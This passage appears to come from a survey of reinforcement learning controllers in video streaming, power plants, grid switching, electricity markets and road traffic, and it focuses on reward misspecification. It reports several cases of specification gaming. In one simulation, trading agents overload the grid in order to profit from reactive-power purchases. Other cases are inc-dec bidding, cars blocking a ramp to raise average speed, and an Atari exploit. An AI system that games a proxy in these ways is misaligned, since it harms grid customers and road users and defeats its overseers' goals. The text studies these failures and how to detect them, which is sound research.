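Researchers have also tried to build better behavior into the controllers. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added rules to Aurora's training to discourage it from continually raising its rate and becoming a "bandwidth hog". Another controller, Orca, runs a classical algorithm and uses a learned policy to adjust its decisions. *Canopy* (2024) builds on Orca and adds a verifier to the training. The verifier measures how far the policy is from provably meeting a requirement, which gives the policy more information to learn from than a pass or fail result would. *Canopy* warns that learned controllers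 trained only for performance can break important requirements in the worst case, so it evidently doesn't treat the classical algorithm as enough protection.

Jay and colleagues proposed a more conventional fallback that would switch to an ordinary protocol when it detected conditions very different from those in training. But Aurora's inputs don't directly show whether other senders are present, so a detector that used only those inputs might not notice a competing sender.

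### Pensieve and the Puffer trial

Video services divide each video into chunks a few seconds long and store each chunk at several bitrates, or amounts of data per second of video. A chunk with a higher bitrate usually looks better but takes longer to download. The player stores upcoming chunks in a buffer, and the video stalls if the buffer runs out.

Pensieve (2017) uses reinforcement learning to choose the bitrate of each chunk, from 300 kilobits per second up to 4.3 Mbps. Its quality score for chunk $i$ has the form

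$$\text{score}_i = q_i - \lambda\,|q_i - q_{i-1}| - \mu\, d_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the chunk's bitrate and $d_i$ is the time the video spends stalled. The middle term discourages sudden changes in quality. Pensieve trained in a simulator that replayed records of network speed, and its developers reported improvements of 12% to 25% over earlier methods.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve in a live trial on Puffer, a free website that streams television channels. Puffer assigned each visit to one of five algorithms at random, without telling the viewers which one they had. The main results cover 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing time:

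| Algorithm | How it works | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC | Plans ahead using recent network speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC | More cautious version of MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | Plans ahead using a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 |

Video stalled slightly less with Pensieve than with the simple rule, but the picture was worse. The difference in stalling may be due to chance. Only 4% of the streams stalled, and even with 2.5 years of viewing per algorithm, the margin of error for stalling was between 13% and 21%. Many earlier comparisons had reported improvements of about this size from tests that lasted hours or days.

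The results were different in an emulator, which imitates a network by replaying recorded speeds. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reported that video in the emulator stalled less with Pensieve than with any other algorithm. They also trained a version of Fugu in the emulator, and it performed very poorly on the real internet.

The simulator's assumptions may be a bigger problem than training on data from the wrong networks, because Pensieve's results were similar when the researchers retrained it on speeds recorded on Puffer itself. A replay treats network speed as fixed, but the speed of a real download depends partly on the size of the chunk. The routing logs had a similar flaw, since the new policy's choices would have changed the recorded response times. The evidence suggests model exploitation more than unfamiliar data, but nobody has shown that Pensieve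 favored the choices its simulator overrated.

Pensieve's reward had a separate flaw, because bitrate is only a proxy for picture quality. Suppose a player has enough bandwidth to upgrade only one of two chunks from 2 to 4 Mbps. The upgrade might improve the picture by 0.2 dB in a still scene and by 3 dB in a car chase, but Pensieve's reward rises equally in both cases. The other four algorithms used SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original, and those that maximized average SSIM delivered better pictures for the same amount of data.

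This doesn't show that Pensieve gamed its reward, because the researchers didn't find that it scored higher than the simple rule on that reward while making the viewing experience worse. The comparison also put Pensieve at a disadvantage, because the researchers couldn't adapt it to use SSIM. They acknowledge that a version that used SSIM might do better.

### Why Fugu relies less on learning

Fugu uses a neural network only to predict how long each version of a chunk would take to download, and a conventional planner then chooses among the versions. The actual download time shows within seconds whether a prediction was right, and the researchers can train the network on downloads from real viewers, so they don't need a simulator that responds to Fugu's decisions. This removes one of the main opportunities for model exploitation.

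The network predicts a range of possible download times with a probability for each. In a live test, video was stalled for several times as much of the viewing time with a version that used only a single best estimate. The cooling controller BCOOLER instead measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of its ten networks differed.

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, but versions that were months old performed just as well. The researchers still couldn't rule out that Fugu would suddenly fail if the audience or its networks changed. Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average, entirely because of people who watched for more than three hours, and the researchers don't know why.

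### Facebook's search for the right reward

Hongzi Mao, who had led the work on both DeepRM and Pensieve, also tested reinforcement learning on Facebook's video service. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a week-long live trial with more than 30 million viewing sessions. The reward for each chunk was

$$r = w_b\, b^{v_b} - w_d\, d^{v_d} + w_c\,\mathbf{1}[d>0],$$

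where $b$ is the bitrate and $d$ is the time spent stalled. The last term counts stalls, so a negative $w_c$ penalizes each one regardless of its length.

Facebook wanted to improve on its existing algorithm in both video quality and stalling, but nobody knew which weights and exponents would achieve this. The team therefore treated the five numbers as settings to search over:

1. It picked 64 random combinations and trained a policy with each one.
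2. It measured each policy's average video quality and stall rate in simulation, on network records that the policy hadn't seen.
3. It fitted a statistical model to the results, to predict which combinations would work well.
4. It trained policies with the most promising combinations and repeated the process.

The team searched for the highest video quality among policies that increased stalling by no more than 5%. The search found the best available trade-offs within three rounds. Many more combinations of weights improved quality than reduced stalling, so guessing the weights could easily have produced a policy with a good bitrate but more stalling. For the live trial, the team chose from the policies that reduced stalling the most.

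The team used the reward only for training and chose its policy by the results, so it didn't have to predict a policy's behavior from the reward weights. But the search still relied on a simulator that replayed network speeds, and it measured video quality essentially by bitrate. The search could therefore correct badly chosen weights, but not simulator errors or a mismatch between bitrate and the quality viewers see.

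In the live trial, the new policy raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with the existing algorithm. On slow connections, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The overall change in bitrate was clear on every day of the week, but Yan and colleagues note that the overall change in stalling could be due to chance. Viewing time, which wasn't part of the reward, rose by 0.2%. These results are modest evidence that the policy helped viewers, and they show no sign of gaming. A measure of picture quality would have made the evidence stronger.

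### Why Facebook deployed a simpler policy

The policy in the live trial wasn't the neural network itself. The team noticed that the network's decisions followed an almost straight-line pattern, so it replaced the network with the formula

$$\text{target bitrate} = \alpha x + \beta o + c,$$

where $x$ is the predicted network speed and $o$ is the amount of video in the buffer. The player then picks the highest available bitrate below the target. Engineers could understand this formula, check it before release and maintain it easily in the video player.

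In simulation, the simpler policy had 0.6% lower video quality and a 0.8% higher stall rate than the neural network. At the 95th percentile, which reflects some of the worst sessions, the stall rate was 8.9% higher. These losses are substantial compared with the gains in the live trial. But training a formula like this directly produced a worse result than Facebook's existing algorithm, so the team needed the neural network to find a good policy, though not to run it.

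The formula also rules out some bad behavior. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, a faster connection or a fuller buffer can never lower the target bitrate. An engineer can confirm this by checking the signs of the two constants, whereas Zangooei and colleagues needed specialized software to check similar requirements for Aurora. A formula with only three constants has less room to exploit quirks of a simulator, but it can still inherit a bad trade-off from the network it copies. Facebook checked for this mainly through a live comparison with its existing algorithm.

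## Power plants, grid switching and electricity markets

A bad experiment in a power system can damage a furnace or cause a blackout, so researchers have mostly trained their controllers on old records or in simulators. DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power plants, used a neural network, but plant staff carried out its recommendations by hand. Facebook's engineers instead replaced their neural network with a formula they could check.

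### How DeepThermal learned from a coal plant's records

In a coal-fired unit, mills grind coal to powder, and blowers push the powder and air into a furnace through 20 to 48 openings. The heat makes steam that drives a turbine. Operators adjust 70 to 100 major controls, mostly valves and dampers. Too little air leaves coal unburned, and too much carries heat up the chimney. Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that raising this by another half a percentage point would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

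DeepThermal, like Xianyuan Zhan's later work on cooling two Chinese server rooms, used offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from logs. The logs covered one to two years and more than 800 sensors, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds. The DeepThermal team also used the logs to train a neural network as a simulator. It predicted what would happen in the mills, then the furnace, then the steam system, with each prediction feeding into the next. The policy learned from a mixture of real and simulated records.

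A policy trained this way could exploit the simulator's errors, so the team added two checks. The sensitivity check makes small random changes to a simulated situation and action and measures how much the prediction varies. If it varies a lot, the learner discards the simulated result. The density check estimates how common the situation and action are in the real records. If the density $p$ is below a threshold $l$, the learner keeps the result but shrinks its reward $r$ to

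$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa$ = 5 and a density 0.2 below the threshold, the reward is halved. An unusual action therefore remains possible, but it has to look twice as good as a familiar one. The formula needs positive rewards, because dividing a negative reward would make it look better.

The sensitivity check detects unstable predictions, so it misses those that are stable but wrong. If a furnace simulator ignored the settings, as early versions of BCOOLER's networks did, its predictions would hardly change when a valve moved slightly, and the check could rate them as reliable. Zhan and colleagues found that their simulator predicted plant data better than four other methods did, but they don't describe testing one setting at a time, the way BCOOLER's engineers did. In separate tests on simulated robots, a lenient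 sensitivity check helped when the learned simulator was good and hurt when it was poor. A furnace operator may not know in advance how good its simulator is.

The reward is

$$r = 0.8\,E + 0.2\,N,$$

where $E$ is combustion efficiency and $N$ is the reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. The team chose these weights because many plants care most about efficiency. In the reward's units, a gain in efficiency outweighs an increase in NOx up to four times as large. This matters because hotter, more complete combustion tends to produce more NOx.

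The limits on electrical load, furnace pressure and temperature are not part of the reward. Instead, the learner must keep a weighted sum of expected violations below a threshold, with weights set by experts. Because the threshold applies only to the sum, the learner could still allow more pressure violations if it reduced temperature violations.

### What the plant tests measured

The team ran live trials, most of them lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, and compared each plant's performance before and after staff followed the recommendations. These are the results from two plants:

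| Plant | Power output | Largest gain in combustion efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

The policy does not appear to have gained efficiency by polluting more. NOx stayed roughly level at Nanning and fell from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic meter in the 200 MW test at Langfang. The exhaust gas in that test also cooled from 137°C to 128°C, so less heat escaped up the chimney.

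The size of the gains is less certain. The table gives the largest improvement over the starting value, not the average, and random fluctuations in efficiency could also produce a positive figure. The tests had no comparison period under ordinary control. The cooler exhaust isn't fully independent evidence, because engineers commonly calculate combustion efficiency from exhaust temperature, oxygen and unburned carbon. A stronger test would measure the coal burned per megawatt-hour while alternating between the old and new methods for several weeks. It might also reveal slow harm, such as deposits building up in the furnace, that an hour-long test would miss.

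DeepThermal was used at four plants, where the software recommended settings and the staff applied them. A screen shows each control's current value above the recommended one, which turns yellow or red as the difference grows. Staff can ignore the advice, so no automatic handover to a fallback controller is needed. An experienced operator would probably reject a dangerous setting, but might not notice a slightly harmful one among dozens. The colors may also encourage operators to comply, because they present a large difference as something to correct, when it could equally mean that the recommendation is strange.

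Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four plants and no specification gaming. They don't say how often staff rejected the advice. A record of those rejections would show which recommendations staff distrusted, and might reveal something missing from the reward.

### How reconnecting a substation relieves a line

A grid operator can't choose which line electricity takes, because the flow divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties. A line that carries too much can overheat and sag toward the ground. Operators usually relieve an overloaded line by paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more.

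van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cheaper method that uses the substations where lines meet. A substation has several busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. If everything is connected to the same busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Dividing the connections between two busbars turns it into two junctions and changes the paths that electricity can take.

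In this invented example, a substation has two 75 MW generators and two lines to the same city, each limited to 90 MW. The long line impedes the flow twice as much as the short one, so it normally carries half as much power.

| | Short line | Long line |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on one busbar | 100 MW (overloaded) | 50 MW |
| One generator and one line on each busbar | 75 MW | 75 MW |

The switch removes the overload without changing what either generator produces. The disadvantage is that each generator now depends on a single line.

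Finding good switching actions is hard because there are so many combinations. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions to encourage research on the problem. All of them take place in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that an agent can't learn by trial and error on the physical network.

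The agents in these competitions can act once every five simulated minutes. After switching a piece of equipment, an agent has to wait before it can change it again. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects automatically. Its flow then moves to other lines and may overload them too. The run ends if any consumer or generator is cut off from the grid.

### Three rewards for the same grid

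Competitors could choose their own training rewards. Let $\rho_e$ be the load on line $e$ as a fraction of its limit, and $\rho_{\max}$ the load on the most heavily used line. van der Sar and colleagues list many rewards, including one that adds up the spare capacity on every line,

$$R_{\text{margins}} = \sum_e \left[1-\min(\rho_e,1)^2\right],$$

and another that looks only at the worst line,

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \begin{cases} 2-\rho_{\max} & \text{if } \rho_{\max} < 0.95,\\ 2-2\rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

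A simpler reward gives one point for every step that the grid survives. For an invented grid with three lines, the rewards for a single step would be:

| Load on the three lines | Margin reward | Worst-line reward | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 120% | 1.50 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 160% | 1.50 | −1.2 | 1 |

The margin reward gives a higher score to a grid with an overloaded line than to a safe one, and the score is the same whether the overload is mild or severe. RTE's team used this formula to score the 2019 competition, as a proxy for the grid's spare capacity. The team's own review, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019), describes it as a poor reward to learn from because it gives no signal about lines that are already overloaded. One of the leading teams wrote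 its own reward with a strong penalty for overloads. The competition score was partly protected against the reversal in the table, since an agent got nothing for a scenario if the grid failed before the end.

The worst-line reward ranks the grids sensibly, but it gives an agent no credit for relieving any other line. The survival reward is closest to the main goal. However, every step earns the same reward until the grid fails, so the learner may need many runs to discover which action caused the failure.

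The winner of the 2023 competition used the worst-line reward but added 4 points whenever the agent did nothing. If one line is at 120%, leaving it alone earns 3.6 points, while a switch that brings the worst line down to 80% earns only 1.2. The immediate reward favors ignoring the overload, although there is also a 10-point penalty if the grid fails. The bonus is meant to discourage needless switching, which operators don't want. The survey doesn't report that the winning agent neglected overloads, and all the agents in the survey also followed some hand-written rules.

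Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also gave their simulated agent a large reward for doing nothing and a small one for a minimal action, and deducted points for overloads. They had tried several rewards and found that a fairly conservative policy kept the grid running longest, even when an opponent was disconnecting lines. This supports a bonus for inaction when the goal is to keep the grid running, but they tested it only on a small grid with 14 substations.

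### High scores and behavior an operator might reject

The organizers' reviews of the 2019 and 2020 competitions describe agents that scored fairly well but behaved in ways an operator might not accept. The reviews don't describe a clear case of specification gaming.

Smart Dispatcher, a hand-written expert system from the 2019 competition, continuously tried to improve the margin score and switched equipment back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded. Marot and colleagues suspect that its own actions caused some of the overloads. It had completed every scenario in the validation round but failed one of the ten in the final test. Smart Dispatcher didn't learn from a reward, so this isn't a reinforcement learning failure, but a learned agent could behave the same way if its reward didn't penalize switching.

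One of the winning agents that year did use reinforcement learning. It was much steadier, but its substations kept drifting away from their standard layout, in which everything is connected to one busbar. The organizers warned that this could cause trouble in long scenarios. The tests lasted only one to three days, and this agent completed all of them. When the organizers later ran month-long scenarios, it failed in five, the other leading agent they examined failed in 11, and Smart Dispatcher failed in nine. They didn't establish whether the drift caused any of the failures, but a good score over three days was weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a month.

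Later teams mostly handled drift with rules rather than rewards. The winner of the 2020 competition returned substations to the standard layout whenever the grid was safe. The 2022 winner also set a minimum time between these returns to keep the grid from switching back and forth between layouts.

The 2020 competition shows that agents can also ignore part of a score. An agent got 80 points for keeping the grid running through a week-long scenario and could earn up to 20 more by reducing the cost of energy losses (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*). No agent won any of those 20 points. The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained its agent only to survive as long as possible. Its average scores on the competition's two tracks were 59 and 51. This was a sensible choice because survival was so difficult, but an operator who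 read the scoring rules might have expected the winner to reduce energy losses too.

Some successful strategies would be hard for a person to approve. The agent that came third on the robustness track, where an opponent disconnected lines, sometimes changed substations up to 15 times in a row. In one scenario, the winner survived the loss of a major line by making 20 changes over four hours, in sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because people find it hard to analyze combinations of more than three changes. Soon afterward, the same agent failed when the opponent disconnected another line. The organizers think a human could probably have handled that situation.

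The long sequences were unexpected but legitimate, because they kept the simulated grid running, which was the purpose of the score. But people would have trouble checking them, and the later failure is a good reason to want them checked. A simpler system that used no learning did almost as well on the other track, which tested how agents coped with different amounts of renewable energy. It chose among 200 switching actions by simulating them and scored 49.3, against 51.1 for the winner.

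All of the top ten agents on each track also simulated possible actions before choosing one. The competition then used simulated physics to determine the outcome, so there was little chance for errors in an agent's model of the grid to mislead it, apart from errors in forecasting supply and demand. On a real grid, the simulator would sometimes be wrong about the lines themselves. High scores in L2RPN are therefore weak evidence of how these agents would cope with model exploitation.

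### Advice for grid operators

Marot and colleagues concluded that their best agent would be more useful as an assistant to an operator than as an autonomous controller. Accordingly, the next competition, in 2021, let agents raise an alarm when they needed human help. An agent earned points for raising the alarm in good time before a failure, and more if it identified the right part of the grid. An agent could have exploited this scoring by raising the alarm constantly, so the organizers gave each one a limited alarm budget.

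The review by Su and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was rarely used in real power systems, and mostly for lower-risk tasks such as managing energy in buildings. Research on grids relied mainly on simulation. In May 2025, van der Sar and colleagues still described the technology as something that could assist operators, and noted that the winners of the 2022 competition had written a paper on fitting their agent into operators' existing work. Neither review is recent enough to show whether any grid operator had let an agent switch lines without human approval by late 2026.

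### How a plant can earn money by generating nothing

People working on behalf of the power plants chose DeepThermal's reward, and the plants would suffer much of the harm if that reward was wrong. In an electricity market, a trading agent's reward is its owner's profit, and the agent may harm other people by pursuing it.

Some markets set a single price for a wide area as if the lines inside it had no limits. The grid operator then checks whether the lines can carry the scheduled power. If they can't, it has some plants reduce their output and pays others to increase theirs. A plant that reduces its output saves fuel, so it may be willing to pay to produce less.

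In this invented example, wind farms fill a 100 MW line out of their region. A 50 MW plant in the same region costs 60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. Plants at the other end of the line can generate for 50, which sets the market price. If the 50 MW plant bids its true cost of 60, it sells nothing.

If the plant bids 40 instead, the market schedules it at the price of 50, and 150 MW is due to cross a line that can carry only 100 MW. The grid operator then needs a generator behind the line to produce less. The plant offers to pay 30 per MWh not to produce, which is more than the wind farms would offer because they have no fuel to save. The operator accepts and buys replacement power at the other end of the line for 50.

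| Per MWh | Honest bid | Low bid |
|---|---|---|
| The plant receives from the market | 0 | 50 |
| The plant pays to be released | 0 | 30 |
| The plant spends on generation | 0 | 0 |
| **The plant's profit** | **0** | **20** |
| **The grid operator's net cost** | **0** | **20** |

The same generators end up producing the same power in both cases. The only difference is that the plant receives 1,000 an hour, which the grid operator will probably recover from its customers.

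The low bid carries some risk. If the operator doesn't release the plant, it has to generate at a cost of 60 and sell at 50, losing 10 per MWh. With a probability $q$ of being released, its expected profit is

$$20q - 10(1-q) = 30q - 10,$$

which is positive if $q$ is greater than one third. A learning agent wouldn't need to understand congestion to discover this. It would only need to find that low bids earn more on windy days.

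This strategy is called inc-dec (short for "increase-decrease") gaming, and people can use it without AI. Researchers have studied it in the German and British markets.

Whether an agent that learned to bid this way would be gaming its specification depends on whose objective is in question. If the owner wanted profit and got it, the agent would not be gaming the owner's reward. But market rules are also a specification, written to provide reliable electricity at a reasonable cost, and the agent would be following them while defeating that purpose. Profit alone might also be a poor proxy for what the owner wants, for instance if the strategy led to a fine.

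### An agent that learned to create the problem it was paid to solve

*ANALYSE* (Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of simulation tools for finding weaknesses like this before anyone exploits them. Users can place a learning agent in a simulated power system, reward it for profit, and see what it finds. A 2021 simulation by members of the same group had already produced an example of such a weakness.

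That simulation had a local market for reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work but helps control voltage. Reactive power must be supplied near where it is needed, so sellers may have few competitors. The simulated grid was based on a rural network with 97 connection points. The agent's owner had nine generators and nine electricity consumers, or loads, near the end of one line.

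The agent could only shift when its loads used electricity, without changing their average use. It couldn't change its generators' offers or output. Its reward was the generators' profit in the reactive power market, minus a penalty for trying to shift the loads more than was possible.

The agent learned to turn its loads up together, which lowered the local voltage and pushed the lines toward their limits. The grid operator's software had to keep voltages and line loads within fixed limits, so it bought reactive power. Generators farther away couldn't help much because the lines were already heavily loaded, so the software had to buy from the agent's own generators. The agent then turned its loads down for a while so that it could do this again later.

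The researchers trained 15 agents separately and tested them on 12 weeks of data that they hadn't seen in training:

| | Normal electricity use | Learned electricity use (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Generators' profit | Baseline | 323% higher |
| Line overloads | 3 | 2,216 |
| Cases of low voltage | 0 | 3,103 |

All 15 agents raised their owner's profit, so the result did not depend on a single training run. However, the researchers chose a setting they expected to be vulnerable. They tripled every load in the network and limited the lines to 60% of capacity. The agents also trained on a model of the grid that a real trader might not have. The simulation shows that the market's rules rewarded harmful behavior under these conditions, but not how profitable it would be in a real market.

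The operator's strict limits were part of the weakness. Firm limits usually protect equipment better than penalties do, but when an operator has to meet a limit at any price, a seller that can push the grid up to that limit can force the operator to buy. The researchers suggest softer limits and more spare network capacity as possible remedies. With a soft limit, the operator could accept a brief, small voltage deviation instead of paying an extreme price, though the equipment might still need a separate hard limit for safety.

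*ANALYSE* extends this approach with a simulated communications network, so an agent could, for example, combine market bids with false data. It also includes simple competing traders. The published example, a network with four connection points, shows how the tools fit together but reports no new profits or exploits.

Tests like this can miss weaknesses. In the 2021 simulation, the researchers also tried a second learning algorithm, which found no way to raise profits in the same market. Wolgast and colleagues warn that an agent with too few possible actions could also give "a false sense of security". A market designer would therefore need to try several algorithms and give the agents a realistic range of actions. Even then, failing to find an exploit wouldn't prove that none exists.

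Monitoring the trader's reward wouldn't reveal the problem, because its profits would look excellent. The grid operator is better placed to notice if a company's electricity use repeatedly jumps just before its generators earn unusually high payments. Proving that the company caused the problem would be harder. The researchers could compare the agent's behavior with a record of the same loads' normal electricity use, but in a real market that information may not be available outside the company.

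## Road traffic: blocked ramps in simulation and a 100-car live trial

In the simulated market for reactive power, one learning algorithm found a way to raise its owner's profits and another didn't. Whether a system games its reward can therefore depend on how well it finds high scores. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this link in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave learners deliberately flawed rewards in four simulators, made the learners more capable, and measured the true reward separately.

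### How larger networks learned to block the ramp

In one task, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving. A neural network controls the acceleration of the others, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind.

The true goal was short commutes without much speeding up and slowing down. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got much longer because of the cars stuck on the ramp.

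In this invented example, a sensor system always counts 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. One driver in ten arrives by the ramp, and every trip is five miles.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp blocked for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the highway | 50 mph | 60 mph |
| Speed of the ramp cars | 40 mph | 0 mph |
| **Average speed (the proxy)** | **49 mph** | **54 mph** |
| Highway driver's trip | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
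| Ramp driver's trip, on average | 7.5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| **Average trip** | **6.2 minutes** | **8 minutes** |

With these figures, the average trip gets longer only if the ramp stays blocked for more than 23 minutes. But the proxy counts a stopped car as 0 mph whether it has waited for one minute or sixty, so it gives the network no incentive to release the car.

### Four ways to make a learner more capable

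Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards of three kinds. They varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew:

| Flaw in the reward | Example from traffic | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A different concept | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
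| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, including the blocked ramp, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the policy's behavior changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and warn that an engineer who extrapolated from smaller networks would miss them.

They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in a single task:

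| What they increased | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Atari game | Rose | Fell, after an initial period of agreement |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | COVID policy | About the same | Fell slightly |

These results are weaker evidence than those for network size. In two of the three, the more capable learner didn't get a better score.

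Some of the harm is also debatable. In the COVID task, the proxy omitted political cost. The larger network imposed social distancing earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might resent restrictions before seeing many people fall ill, but a health official might call it good policy. In a diabetes task, the larger network reduced patients' risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. The blocked ramp is a clearer case of specification gaming because hardly anyone would defend it.

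More capable agents sometimes did better on the true goal. In the Atari game, that goal was to score points, but one proxy rewarded agents for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points. A few agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hurt it.

An operator who checked whether a proxy and the true goal usually rise together would often have failed to detect a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues examined this correlation in four tasks and found it negative only for the blocked ramp. Gaming also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive.

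Later evidence supports the general link more than the sudden shifts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase in gaming in language models, but it came from additional reinforcement learning, not larger networks. Their finding also doesn't show how often a traffic controller would change its behavior abruptly.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compare a suspect policy with a trusted one, usually a small network that people have checked. At regular intervals in a simulated run, a detector calculates how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. It then combines these differences into one score, using their average or range.

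The researchers measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. On the blocked ramp, a detector based on the average difference did so 53% of the time, and one based on the range 71%. The range-based detector reached 88% on the COVID task but 57% when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. Each of the three reported detectors fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

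Even the 71% is uncertain, because the blocked-ramp test had only 23 policies, seven of them problematic. A detector that guessed would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The detectors also measure difference rather than harm, so they could flag a policy that is unusual but legitimate. For blocked ramps, an alarm on the longest wait at the ramp would be simpler and probably more reliable.

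### The Interstate 24 trial

Engineers working on a real highway tried to rule out such shortcuts before training. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of four US universities, ran a live trial with 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The trial lasted five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, and *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes it as the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

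The target was stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up for no visible reason. A car that leaves more room ahead can drive through a wave at a steadier speed, and so can the cars behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) cites an earlier experiment on a circular track, in which a single car with a hand-written controller cut fuel use by 20% to 40%.

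Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe the learned controller that ran on 97 of the 100 cars. A central server suggested a speed for each car, using reports from the test cars and commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. A neural network in the car then chose a speed and a following gap for the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control. Its reward in training was

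$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{sp}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4\,\mathbf{1}[h \le h_{\min} \text{ or } h \ge h_{\max}].$$

Here $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_{\text{sp}}$ the suggested speed, and $h$ the distance to the car ahead. $E_i$ is the estimated fuel use of car $i$, and the $c$ terms are weights. The last term penalizes following too closely or falling too far behind.

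### Closing off the expected shortcuts

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain the reasoning behind a similar reward. Their controller set the car's acceleration directly, and they report results only from simulation. They point out that a car could save fuel by stopping, or could drive more smoothly by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap. They dealt with this in several ways:

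- The reward penalized gaps outside a permitted range.
- A smaller penalty grew with the gap, measured in seconds of driving, to discourage large gaps within that range.
- If the gap exceeded 120 meters or six seconds, whichever was longer, the car had to accelerate.
- If the car was within about six seconds of a collision, calculated with a safety margin, it had to brake as hard as the controller allowed.

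The first penalty was 0.6 per step. The penalty for even the hardest permitted braking was only 0.18, so the policy couldn't increase its reward by leaving the range just to avoid braking.

The fuel term covered the automated car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it. Suppose the automated car could save 1 unit of fuel by driving in a way that made each follower use 0.1 units more. A reward based only on the automated car's fuel would rise, even though the 25 vehicles together would use 1.4 units more. Aurora's reward for sending network traffic had no similar term covering other senders.

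Lichtlé and colleagues found that raising the upper limit on the gap saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through. In their test with the most traffic waves, where 4% of cars were automated and drivers changed lanes, fuel economy improved by 15% and throughput fell by 5%.

In the live trial, the safety layer beneath the policy was the manufacturer's cruise control, which kept its normal collision protections. The policy could only request settings that a driver could choose with the steering wheel buttons. The software also kept the requested speed between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the past second. Because these last two limits follow the car's recent speed, they prevent an abrupt change but not a gradual slowdown to 20 mph. More than 150 hired drivers worked in shifts behind the wheel and turned the system on in their assigned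 lanes. It reverted to ordinary cruise control off the highway.

### A policy that saved fuel by driving slowly

Before the trial, the team compared its candidate controllers in simulation, again with 4% of the cars automated. Jang and colleagues give results for two learned policies and for the combination that the team deployed. The ranges cover two versions of the system that suggests speeds, and all changes are relative to human drivers:

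| Policy | Fuel per mile, in waves | Speed, in waves | Fuel per mile, open road | Speed, open road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | −18% to −23% | −2% | −25% to −29% | −28% to −34% |
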